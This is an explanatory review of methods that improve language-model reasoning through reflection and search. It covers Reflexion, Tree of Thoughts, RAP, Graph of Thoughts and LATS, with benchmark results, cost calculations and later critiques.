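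*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy*, a 2024 paper on filtering model-written tests, found that Reflexion solved significantly more problems when a larger share of its tests were valid.

To separate the effects of the tests and the reflections, Shinn and colleagues removed each in turn. They used GPT-4 on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

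| Self-written tests | Reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests did worse than a single attempt. Without tests to identify programs that already worked, the model kept revising them and sometimes broke them. Tests without reflection did not help either, even though the model received the failed tests. On these figures, the model needed tests to determine when to revise and reflection to fix the program when a test failed.

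The sample is small, though. Each 8-point difference is a net change of four problems. Even if only four results changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a split one time in eight. The MBPP result is consistent with the harm from revising without a check, but larger experiments are needed to support the benefit of adding reflection to tests.

The benefit of Reflexion also depends on the model. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, the HumanEval score was 26% both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-reflection appears only in stronger models. Self-Refine had also failed with the weak model Vicuna-13B.

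### When the lessons are wrong

WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. Reflexion raised the success rate from 33% to 35% over four trials, while plain retrying raised it to 34%. Shinn and colleagues then stopped the experiment because the reflections were not helpful. They largely attributed this to the shop's search engine, since a good plan cannot succeed if the search doesn't return the right product.

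*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined the logs that Shinn and colleagues had released and found weaknesses in the reflections. In the WebShop runs where the model kept writing nearly the same lesson, 121 of 218 lessons described the failure, such as clicking on the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the item had failed to meet. These lessons gave the model almost no information beyond the fact that the attempt had failed.

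Dixit and colleagues found a more serious problem in ALFWorld. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had memories in which at least half of the later lessons were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from these 16 tasks mentioned the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game restated the correct task at the start of every trial.

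Tasks with repetitive lessons took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. But harder tasks also give the model more chances to repeat itself, so the lessons may not have caused the delay. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each trial. The agent failed 14 of them in all ten trials, which points to a lack of ability more than to bad lessons. It solved the other two in one trial, compared with seven and eight in the original runs, and Dixit and colleagues present this as proof that the memory did harm. But if the agent succeeded on its first attempt, the comparison is weak evidence, because ordinary Reflexion also starts with an empty memory.

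Ozer and colleagues also found repetition in their replication. On HumanEval, the model would write the same faulty loop or off-by-one error in attempt after attempt, and its reflections often restated or defended the faulty reasoning. Ozer and colleagues suspected that one model should not act, judge and reflect, so they had several critics with different assigned roles debate each failure. All of the critics ran on the same GPT-3.5 model. This raised the score on HotpotQA from 44% to 47%, a difference of three questions, and the score on HumanEval from 76.4% to 82.6%.

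A wrong lesson can do more damage the longer the agent keeps it. In Reflexion, it can affect at most the remaining trials of one task. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that in an agent that runs for weeks, one false lesson could affect thousands of later decisions. It describes a possible remedy: requiring the agent to cite specific events from its record for every lesson it stores.

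Dixit and colleagues tried a similar approach, using a small program to search the record of each failed trial for commands that had no effect or were repeated. The program put these commands into the reflection prompt together with the task. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. When they switched to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, and left the method unchanged, all 142 lessons named the right object, and the agent solved two tasks.

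## How Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions

Tree of Thoughts scores partial solutions along the way, so it can abandon a bad start after one step and try another, whereas Reflexion looks for mistakes only after an attempt ends. Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind released Tree of Thoughts in May 2023 and tested it mainly with GPT-4, on puzzles the model could hardly ever solve with a single chain of thought.

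In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. Most trees are too big to explore completely, so a search program needs a heuristic, a rough guide to which branches look promising. Programmers wrote the heuristics for the chess computer Deep Blue, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own through training. In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to have the language model assess how promising each partial solution looked.

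### Four design choices

A thought is one unit of text that advances a partial solution. A state is the problem $x$ together with the thoughts so far:

$$s=[x,z_1,\dots,z_i]$$

Users of Tree of Thoughts must first decide how much text counts as one thought. A thought is an equation in the Game of 24, a word in a crossword, and can be a plan for the whole passage in a writing task. A useful thought is long enough for the model to judge its prospects, unlike a single token, and short enough for the model to write several good versions of it, unlike an entire book.

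The second choice is how to get several different thoughts from the same state. For long thoughts, Yao and colleagues drew several independent samples. Short thoughts, such as equations, are often identical when sampled independently, so they had the model list several next steps in a single call, where it can avoid repeating steps already in the list.

The state evaluator, the prompt that judges how promising a state is, can also take two forms. It can score each state separately, either in words or as a number. In an example from *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) for the puzzle 4, 5, 6, 10, the model gave 0.7 to the state 4, 4, 5, which makes 24 as 4 × 5 + 4, and 0.1 to the state 5, 10, 10, which cannot. The evaluator can instead show the model all the candidates and ask it to vote for the best. Voting suits texts, because it is easier to say which of five plans is best than to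 give one plan a meaningful score. The program can repeat either kind of call and add up the results, which takes more computation but makes the ranking steadier. The scores can be rough, as long as they usually rank a solvable state high enough for the search to keep it.

The last choice is the order in which the program explores the tree.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search advances several states at the same time, one step per round. It has a breadth limit $b$, the number of states that survive each round, and a fixed number of rounds $T$:

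1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. Have the model generate next thoughts for every state in the set.
3. Have the model score each new state.
4. Keep the $b$ states with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $T$ rounds are complete, then have the model write an answer from the best remaining state.

If $S'_t$ is the set of all new states in round $t$ and $V(s)$ is the score of state $s$, the surviving set is

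$$S_t=\arg\max_{S\subset S'_t,\;|S|=b}\;\sum_{s\in S}V(s)$$

Textbook breadth-first search discards no states, and computer scientists usually use the name beam search for the version that limits how many states it keeps. Such loose vocabulary is common in this area. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon criticizes the inconsistent terms and ad hoc implementations, and restates the method in classical search terms.

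Depth-first search follows one line of thought as far as it will go:

1. From the current state, have the model generate next thoughts and sort them, with the most promising first.
2. Take the first thought on the list and score the state it leads to.
3. If the score is above a threshold, move to that state and go back to step 1. If not, drop the thought and everything that might have followed from it (pruning), and try the next one on the list.
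4. When a state has no thoughts left to try, return to the state before it (backtracking) and continue with that state's list.
5. Whenever a line reaches the final step, record its answer.

Breadth-first search cannot return to a state it has dropped, while depth-first search can go back to an early decision and change it. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search where a solution took at most three thoughts, and depth-first search for crosswords, which take up to ten. They left more complex algorithms to later work, including Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a state's value by repeatedly trying out continuations from it.

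In this framework, an ordinary chain of thought is a tree with only one branch at each node. Self-consistency samples many such chains and compares only their final answers.

### The Game of 24, step by step

Take the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13, which Yao and colleagues use as their illustration. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). As a sequence of thoughts, it reads:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
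- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

The search begins with a proposal call. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that reprints and runs the original prompts, shows that this prompt contains one worked example, the numbers 2, 8, 8, 14 with eight possible next steps. It never mentions 24. The model just lists legal moves, and only the evaluator takes the goal into account. For 4, 9, 10, 13, the list might include these:

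| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: (19 − 13) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |

There are 18 ways to add, subtract or multiply two of the four numbers, if one always subtracts the smaller from the larger. Of these, only the four steps marked "yes" can still lead to 24.

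The program next copies the remaining numbers from each proposal into the evaluation prompt. The model tries a few combinations and gives a verdict of "sure", "likely" or "impossible" (the Tree of Thoughts paper calls the middle verdict "maybe"). The model does this three times for every state. According to Hugging Face, the program counts each "sure" as 20 points, each "likely" as 1 and each "impossible" as 0.001. A state with two "sure" verdicts and one "likely" gets 41 points, while one with three "likely" verdicts gets 3.

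A single "sure" therefore outweighs any combination of the other verdicts. This suits the game because the model normally writes "sure" after finding a combination that equals 24, whereas the other verdicts may only mean that it tried the wrong ones. If one evaluation has a 50% chance of finding the solution, at least one of three will find it 87.5% of the time.

The program keeps the five highest-scoring states, which leaves room for all four good first steps. In the second round, the model proposes moves from each of the five. From 4, 4, 10 it can reach 4 and 6 by subtracting, or 8 and 10 by adding the two fours. Only two numbers remain, so the evaluator can try every operation and determine whether they can make 24. It should reject 8 and 10 and approve 4 and 6. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24. One prompt then has the model combine the three equations into one expression, and another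 has it check the result.

This puzzle helps explain the method but is no evidence that it works, because the prompts already contain the answer. One of the eight worked examples in the evaluation prompt is the state 4, 4, 10, with the verdict "sure". The prompt for the final expression includes the full puzzle, 4, 9, 10, 13, solved with different steps.

The number of calls depends on how many steps the model proposes. In Hugging Face's runs, it listed six next steps for one set of three numbers and four for a pair. Assuming eight for the original four numbers, as in the prompt's example, one game needs:

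| Round | Proposal or answer calls | New states | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First equation | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Second equation | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| Third equation | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Final expression | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 16 | 63 | 189 |

The model therefore generates 205 pieces of text, but in only 79 requests, because one request can return all three evaluations of a state. Published counts vary for similar reasons. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) lists 109 requests per game. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates about 70 states with four calls each, or 280 calls. That is probably too high, because one proposal call creates several states.

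### Results on 100 hard games

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. They tested on the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. An answer counted as correct if it was a valid expression that equalled 24 and used each input number exactly once.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
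| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to 10 revisions, with the model told when its answer is wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, chosen by an oracle | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by an oracle | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% |

A single chain solved a game 4% of the time on average. If that chance were the same for every game, 100 independent chains would solve 98% of the games. They solved 49%, so the model's chance must have been close to zero on about half the games. It presumably kept choosing the same few bad openings on those games, since about 60% of all its chains failed at the first equation. A proposal prompt avoids this by making the model write down many different openings, including ones it would rarely choose by itself.

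In the Game of 24, choosing the best of 100 chains needs no answer key, because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. A user could therefore get the 49% result in practice, and it is the strongest baseline in the table.

Even when the program kept only one state per round, it solved 45% of games. That version could not go back or pursue alternatives, so its advantage over a single chain came from comparing several next steps before choosing one. Keeping five states raised the success rate to 74%, since a solvable state was then kept even if the evaluator ranked it fourth or fifth.

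The 74% comes from a single run. The PyPI page for the released code, *tree of thoughts llm*, reports a later run that scored 69% and attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output.

Yao and colleagues also ran the search with GPT-3.5, which solved only 19% of the games, even after they expanded the proposal prompt from one example to three. They then had one model propose the steps and the other evaluate them:

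| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Using the weaker model as evaluator lowered the score by 10 to 12 points, while using it to generate the steps lowered it by 43 to 45. In Self-Refine, by contrast, poor feedback was the main obstacle in mathematics. The Game of 24 makes evaluation unusually easy, because the model can support a rating of "sure" with an equation. The generating model has to do the arithmetic correctly and copy out the right remaining numbers every time, and a mistake in either spoils every later step on that branch.

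### What the search cost

Yao and colleagues measured the cost per game:

| Method | Tokens generated | Cost per game | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% |

Tree of Thoughts generated about as many tokens as 82 chains of thought but cost more than 100 of them because of its input tokens. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so the 5,500 output tokens cost 33 cents. The remaining 41 cents would pay for nearly 14,000 input tokens. Yao and colleagues report 1,400, which is probably a misprint, and Sel and colleagues list 13,900. The search sends dozens of separate requests, each with its own worked examples, whereas the model can process the prompt once for a whole batch of chains.

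At these prices, $0.74 would have bought about 157 chains. Yao and colleagues stopped at 100, so their experiment does not show how many games independent chains would solve for the same money, but 57 more chains would probably not have closed the 25-point gap. Yao and colleagues also pointed out ways to save money, such as stopping as soon as the search finds a solution, or keeping fewer than five states when the evaluator has rated some of them impossible.

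The Tree of Thoughts paper estimates that, across tasks, the method generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, and recommends it only for problems on which a chain of thought struggles.

### Planning a short passage

For their second task, Yao and colleagues gave the model four random sentences and asked it to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with one of those sentences. In Hugging Face's example, one sentence is about handstands and another is about space smelling of seared steak.

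The tree has two levels. The model writes five plans and votes five times on which is best, then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. In Hugging Face's run, a plan about an adventurous man who becomes an astronaut won by four votes to one, and the chosen passage won by three to two.

GPT-4 rated the coherence of the passages from 1 to 10. Over 100 tasks, the passages it wrote directly averaged 6.19, those it wrote after a plan in the same chain of thought averaged 6.93, and those it wrote with Tree of Thoughts averaged 7.56. GPT-3.5 improved more, from 4.47 with direct writing to 6.62 with Tree of Thoughts, which is higher than GPT-4's score for direct writing.

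GPT-4 was judging its own work here, but a human comparison also favored Tree of Thoughts. Some of the paper's authors compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. A 41 to 21 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

It's less clear that the tree search caused the improvement. Yao and colleagues also tried a loop much like Self-Refine, in which the model wrote a passage directly, then revised it up to five times or until it judged the passage perfectly coherent. That loop scored 7.67, slightly more than Tree of Thoughts. Applying the same revision to the Tree of Thoughts passages raised their score to 7.91. The experiment also lacks the simplest comparison, a vote on five passages written without separate plans, so one cannot tell how much of the gain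 came from choosing a good plan and how much from having five passages to choose from. Tree of Thoughts cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a chain of thought.

### Crosswords, pruning and backtracking

For the third task, Yao and colleagues tested 20 crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with five words across and five down. Only this task needed depth-first search, because an early word can look right and turn out to be impossible several words later.

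At every state, the program works out which letters of the unfilled words are already fixed. It then asks the model five times for the next word to fill in and how confident it is, and combines the replies into a ranked list. To evaluate a state, the model judges whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer that fits its known letters. Suppose the clue is "to heap" and the words across have fixed the first two letters as T and M. No English word fits, so the program prunes that state and goes back to try another option. It stops after 100 steps and returns the grid from the state with the most words filled in.

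| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree of Thoughts, with an oracle choosing which grid to return | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree of Thoughts without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree of Thoughts without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

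Backtracking mattered most. Without it, the program kept filling in the most promising word for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words, but the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%, only a little better than with chain of thought. Overwriting words evidently did not make up for being unable to return to an earlier grid and take a different branch.

The results for pruning are more mixed. Turning it off lowered the share of correct words to 41.5%, because the program spent many of its 100 steps on hopeless grids. But the search without pruning found complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which the normal search had failed to solve. It returned only one of the four, because the rule for choosing the final grid did not select the others. GPT-4, as the evaluator, sometimes rejected correct words that it didn't recognise, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which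 it took for a misspelling of "agenda".

The normal search had a similar problem with its final choice. It reached a correct grid in seven puzzles but returned it in four. Failing to pick a correct answer after finding it also limits repeated sampling, although here a better rule for choosing the grid might have fixed much of the problem.

According to Sel and colleagues, a crossword takes more than 200 requests, with 96,700 input tokens and 21,800 output tokens in total. At GPT-4's prices, that costs about $4.20 per puzzle, or $84 for all 20, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' estimate of under $100.

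### Small gains on ordinary questions

The three main tasks were new, and Yao and colleagues chose them because they were hard for GPT-4. They also tried a general version of the method on 100 questions from each of two established benchmarks, GSM8K and StrategyQA. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. In this version, the model wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions based on it and voted for one of those.

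| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51% | 73% |
| Chain of thought | 86% | 82% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 90% | 83% |

Each benchmark had 100 questions, so the gains over a chain of thought were four questions on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, and either could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues explained that GPT-4 was already good at GSM8K, and that its failures on StrategyQA came more from missing knowledge than from poor reasoning. Searching among strategies would not supply that knowledge. They did not compare Tree of Thoughts with a majority vote over a similar number of chains. Majority voting had produced much larger gains for PaLM on GSM8K.

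### How much of the search people designed by hand

Tree of Thoughts needs no training, but people have to adapt it to each task. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues defined a thought as one equation and a solution as three. They wrote a proposal prompt with an example list of moves, and an evaluation prompt with eight examples that include rules of thumb such as "too big" and "too small". They also set the score for each verdict and wrote code to extract the remaining numbers. The crossword program also tracks which letters go where, which the model does badly. When Sel and colleagues left this to GPT-4, its second most common error was reading the wrong letter pattern from the grid.

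The improvement required several proposals per step and an evaluation of each. Dividing the problem into equations was not enough by itself. The chain-of-thought prompt in the same experiment also divided it into three equations and listed the remaining numbers after each one, but it solved only 4% of the games.

The division does make those evaluations much easier, though. In the Game of 24, only the remaining numbers matter, so the program can discard the history and give the model a smaller puzzle after every equation. By the second round, the model has only two numbers to check. A plan for solving a word problem may be hard to judge until someone has carried it out, so the model has much less information when it votes between five plans. This probably helps to explain the small gains on GSM8K, but the experiments cannot separate it from the effect of GPT-4's high starting score, which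 left at most 14 points to gain.

The puzzles are also small enough for an ordinary program to solve without a language model. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, found that the full search tree of a Game of 24 contains 3,698 states on average. A classical rule that skips states that aren't sufficiently new can discard 88.2% of them. A computer can search the whole tree in well under a second, and it will find a solution if there is one.

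Tree of Thoughts does not guarantee that every solution it returns is valid (soundness) or that it finds a solution whenever one exists (completeness). *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) criticises language-model planning methods for giving up these two standard properties of search algorithms while also being inefficient. A language model can make an arithmetic mistake, leave out the one move that works or call a solvable state impossible. Katz and colleagues instead have the model write code for the parts of the search and then run an ordinary search program. Their criticism applies most strongly to puzzles with exact rules. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a coherent passage, so a model's rough judgement may be the only heuristic available for that task.

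Algorithm of Thoughts, by Sel and colleagues, searches without a separate program. Its prompt contains examples of a search, including failed branches and returns to earlier states, and the model writes out its own search in a single text. With GPT-4, this solved 71% of the same 100 games, using one request per game. Each request used 5,450 input tokens and about 1,000 output tokens, which would have cost around 22 cents at 2023 prices, less than a third of the cost of Tree of Thoughts. On crosswords, it got 52% of the words right with two requests. Sel and colleagues present this as an improvement on Tree of Thoughts, for which they list 46.5%, but Yao and colleagues reported 60% for the same method.

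Chain-of-thought examples contain only steps that lead directly to the answer. Sel and colleagues' examples also show what to do when a step fails, and that was enough for GPT-4 to get most of the benefit of a tree search without a program to manage the tree. The examples still depended on human knowledge of the game, since Sel and colleagues based them on their own solutions to similar puzzles. With a general prompt and no examples, their method scored 89% on GSM8K and 84% on StrategyQA, almost the same as Tree of Thoughts.

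## Later tree and graph searches and the tasks they suit

Tree of Thoughts scores a partial solution when it first appears, and its breadth-first version cannot return to a state it has dropped. Its branches stay separate, and all its information comes from the model itself. Three successors from 2023 each changed part of this design. Broader tests later showed that such searches improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others, depending largely on how well the program distinguishes good partial solutions from bad ones.

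### RAP predicts where each step leads

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which uses one model both as an agent that proposes actions and as a world model that predicts the state each action would produce. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into given stacks, an action moves a block and a state describes where every block is. In a word problem, an action is a sub-question and the new state adds its answer.

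Writing out the state lets the program compare it with the goal. It also lets the model evaluate the next move from the current position without rereading the history, as writing out the remaining numbers does in the Game of 24.

RAP gives every step a reward that depends on the task. This reward can be the probability the model assigned to the action, the share of repeated answers to a sub-question that agree, or the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. In Blocksworld, the program also counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

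RAP then runs Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the original problem, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing one action at each level, until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions from that state and predicts where each one leads.
3. Simulation: the program plays on from there to the end, taking the action with the highest immediate reward at each step.
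4. Back-propagation: the program uses the rewards on this path to update the estimated value of every action along it.

In the selection phase, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ in $s$. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and $w$ sets the weight of this term.

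Suppose the search has visited a state ten times, trying action A eight times with an average reward of 0.6 and action B twice with an average of 0.4. With $w=0.5$, the scores are

$$A:\;0.6+0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{8}}\approx0.87\qquad B:\;0.4+0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{2}}\approx0.94$$

The search therefore tries B again, despite its lower average. If this attempt receives a reward of only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.75, so the search visits A next. This example follows the usual rule of averaging the rewards. On mathematics, RAP instead keeps the best average reward found on any continuation.

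Hao and colleagues tested RAP on 201 Blocksworld problems with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta:

| Shortest possible plan | LLaMA, chain of thought | LLaMA, best of 10 chains chosen by an oracle | GPT-4, chain of thought | LLaMA, RAP with 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 17% | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 steps | 2% | 7% | 63% | 88% |
| 6 steps | 0% | 0% | 40% | 42% |

RAP solved 64% of the problems, compared with about 48% for the much stronger GPT-4. Part of this gain came from human knowledge of the puzzle. The program gave RAP the legal moves in each position and added a very large reward when a predicted state met the whole goal, while the chain-of-thought prompts included neither. The model still had to track the blocks correctly, because the program worked from the model's predictions.

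The margin was smaller on GSM8K, where the program had no such rules. RAP scored 51.6% when the answers from ten iterations were combined, compared with 46.8% for self-consistency with ten chains. An iteration also takes more computation than a chain, since the model has to propose, answer and assess several sub-questions.

### Graph of Thoughts merges branches

In a tree, one branch cannot use results from another. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by letting the model build a new thought from several earlier ones. It can also send a thought back to the model for improvement, as Self-Refine does with a draft.

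"Graph of Thoughts" uses sorting a list of digits with many repeats as its main example. GPT-3.5 miscounts the repeats when the list is long. The program therefore splits the list, has the model sort each part, keeps the best attempts and has the model merge the sorted parts. Ordinary code calculates each result's error by adding the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order to the number of missing or extra digits. If the model sorts 3, 1, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 3, the order is right but a 1 is missing, so the error is 1.

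For lists of 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than Tree of Thoughts and cost over 31% less. Its advantage in median error over a cheaper version of Tree of Thoughts grew with list length, from negligible for 32 digits to 61% for 64 and 69% for 128.

Besta and colleagues attribute the gain to breaking the task into parts the model can handle and merging the results. It is hard to credit the graph search alone, because a person had to plan the splitting and merging before the program started. One of their tasks, sorting, is also better suited to an ordinary program. Another, merging several overlapping confidentiality agreements into one document, is closer to a real use, but the model itself had to grade how much information the result kept and how much it repeated.

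### LATS acts in an environment and reflects on failures

RAP uses the model to predict the results of actions. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which carries the actions out and stores the environment's responses in the tree. The model then doesn't need to predict the next state, but the program must be able to return to earlier states. This is easy with a search engine or a simulated shop, but may be impossible once an agent has placed a real order.

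LATS keeps the four phases of Monte Carlo tree search and adds two more. After each expansion, it evaluates the new states with a weighted average of two scores:

$$V(s)=\lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is the rating the model gives after seeing the environment's reply. $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is higher for actions the model proposed repeatedly, an idea from self-consistency. When an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection, as in Reflexion, and the program adds it to later prompts for choosing and evaluating actions.

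On 100 HotpotQA questions, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly, compared with 51% for Reflexion and 32% for a single ReAct attempt. Taking the best of 250 independent ReAct attempts gave 42%. As in the Reflexion experiment, the environment checked every submitted answer against the answer key. All the methods that searched or retried could use this feedback, so the comparison between them is informative, but an agent without an answer key should not be expected to reach 63%.

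Removing the reflections lowered the score to 58%, and removing the model's ratings lowered it to 37%. Most of the gain over simple retries therefore depended on a usable evaluator.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to compare the searches on the Game of 24. Tree of Thoughts solved 20% of the games, RAP 40% and LATS 44%. The game has remained a popular test, although success on it is weak evidence of success on other tasks. The search algorithm in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81% of the 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used.

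### Eleven tasks, with mixed results

Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested these methods more widely on Sys2Bench, their benchmark of eleven tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense, combinatorial puzzles and planning. They ran chain of thought, self-consistency with five chains and Tree of Thoughts on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but ran RAP only on the smallest Llama. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, for an answer directly.

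These are the results on nine of the tasks for the largest Llama, with 405 billion weights, and for o1:

| Task | Llama, self-consistency | Llama, Tree of Thoughts | o1, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 6% | 69% | 73% |
| Packing items into the fewest bins | 64% | 81% | 99% |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions | 78.5% | 79.5% | 81% |
| GSM8K, word problems | 97.5% | 96.0% | 98% |
| AQuA, algebra problems | 86.2% | 85.8% | 91% |
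| Scheduling a meeting | 45.6% | 40.0% | 90% |
| Planning a trip | 34.3% | 29.5% | 58.3% |
| Blocksworld | 52.1% | 19.9% | 99.2% |
| Solving a 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Tree search was clearly better only on the two combinatorial puzzles. On the Game of 24, it raised GPT-4o's score from 14% with a chain of thought to 62%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 13% to 42%. Llama 8B's score fell from 6% to 1%, presumably because it could not propose or judge the steps well enough. The gain on bin packing was less consistent, and GPT-4o scored lower with Tree of Thoughts (77%) than with self-consistency (86%).

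Without a scaffold, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1 solved 77% and 73% of the Game of 24 puzzles, both above the best Tree of Thoughts score. Running Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o on 100 games cost about $60.

Searching through more turns of a Rubik's Cube also does not help if the model cannot work out what a turn does to the cube, because it then has no sound basis for choosing among them.

### Why voting beat tree search on arithmetic

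On GSM8K, Llama 8B scored 79.8% with a single chain of thought, 86.7% with self-consistency and 60.0% with Tree of Thoughts. Parashar and colleagues explain that the model has to choose among intermediate steps during the search but is poor at checking them, so it keeps wrong steps and builds on them. Self-consistency does not require the model to judge intermediate steps.

Poor judgement alone may not explain the whole drop. Choosing at random among ordinary continuations should do about as well as a single chain, yet the search did almost 20 points worse. Either the evaluator rated wrong steps above right ones, or prompting for separate steps produced worse steps than the model writes in a normal solution. Asking for several different next steps is useful when a model's usual opening is bad, as in the Game of 24. On a word problem, the usual next step is probably right and the alternatives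 are more likely to be mistakes.

On GSM8K, the failed Tree of Thoughts search also used about 18 times as many tokens as self-consistency. RAP scored 87.3%, slightly above self-consistency, but used about 41 times as many tokens.

Extra material can also hurt performance on factual questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 52.9% with a chain of thought and 38.2% with Tree of Thoughts. Parashar and colleagues report that generating additional facts often led the models to invent things when the questions needed only one or two words in answer.

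In the planning tasks, the benefit of Tree of Thoughts with the largest Llama shrank once a plan needed more than about four steps, and the method eventually did worse than a chain of thought. Parashar and colleagues suggest that errors in choosing steps accumulate. For example, if each round has a 90% chance of keeping a state that can still lead to a solution, the chance that such a state remains is 73% after three rounds and 28% after twelve.

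Results on Blocksworld show that the design of a search can matter as much as its length. With the smallest Llama, RAP solved 46.8% of the problems and Tree of Thoughts 13.9%, though RAP used less than half as many tokens. RAP's scaffold tracked the predicted position of the blocks and compared it with the goal, which gave the search a definite basis for evaluation. However, when Hao and colleagues tested RAP with Llama 2 70B on the full set of Blocksworld problems, using prompt examples that did not match the length of the plan, its success rate fell from 76% on four-step problems to 9% on twelve-step ones.

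### How accurate the evaluator must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good an evaluator must be before tree search is worthwhile. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open programming model, write database queries, and short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. They compared repeated correction and a form of Monte Carlo tree search with a best-of-five baseline, in which the evaluator picks one of five finished programs.

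They first built an artificial evaluator with access to the right answer and varied its accuracy by making it give the opposite score a set fraction of the time. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to overtake them. The correction loop usually showed no clear advantage over best-of-five until the evaluator was perfect.

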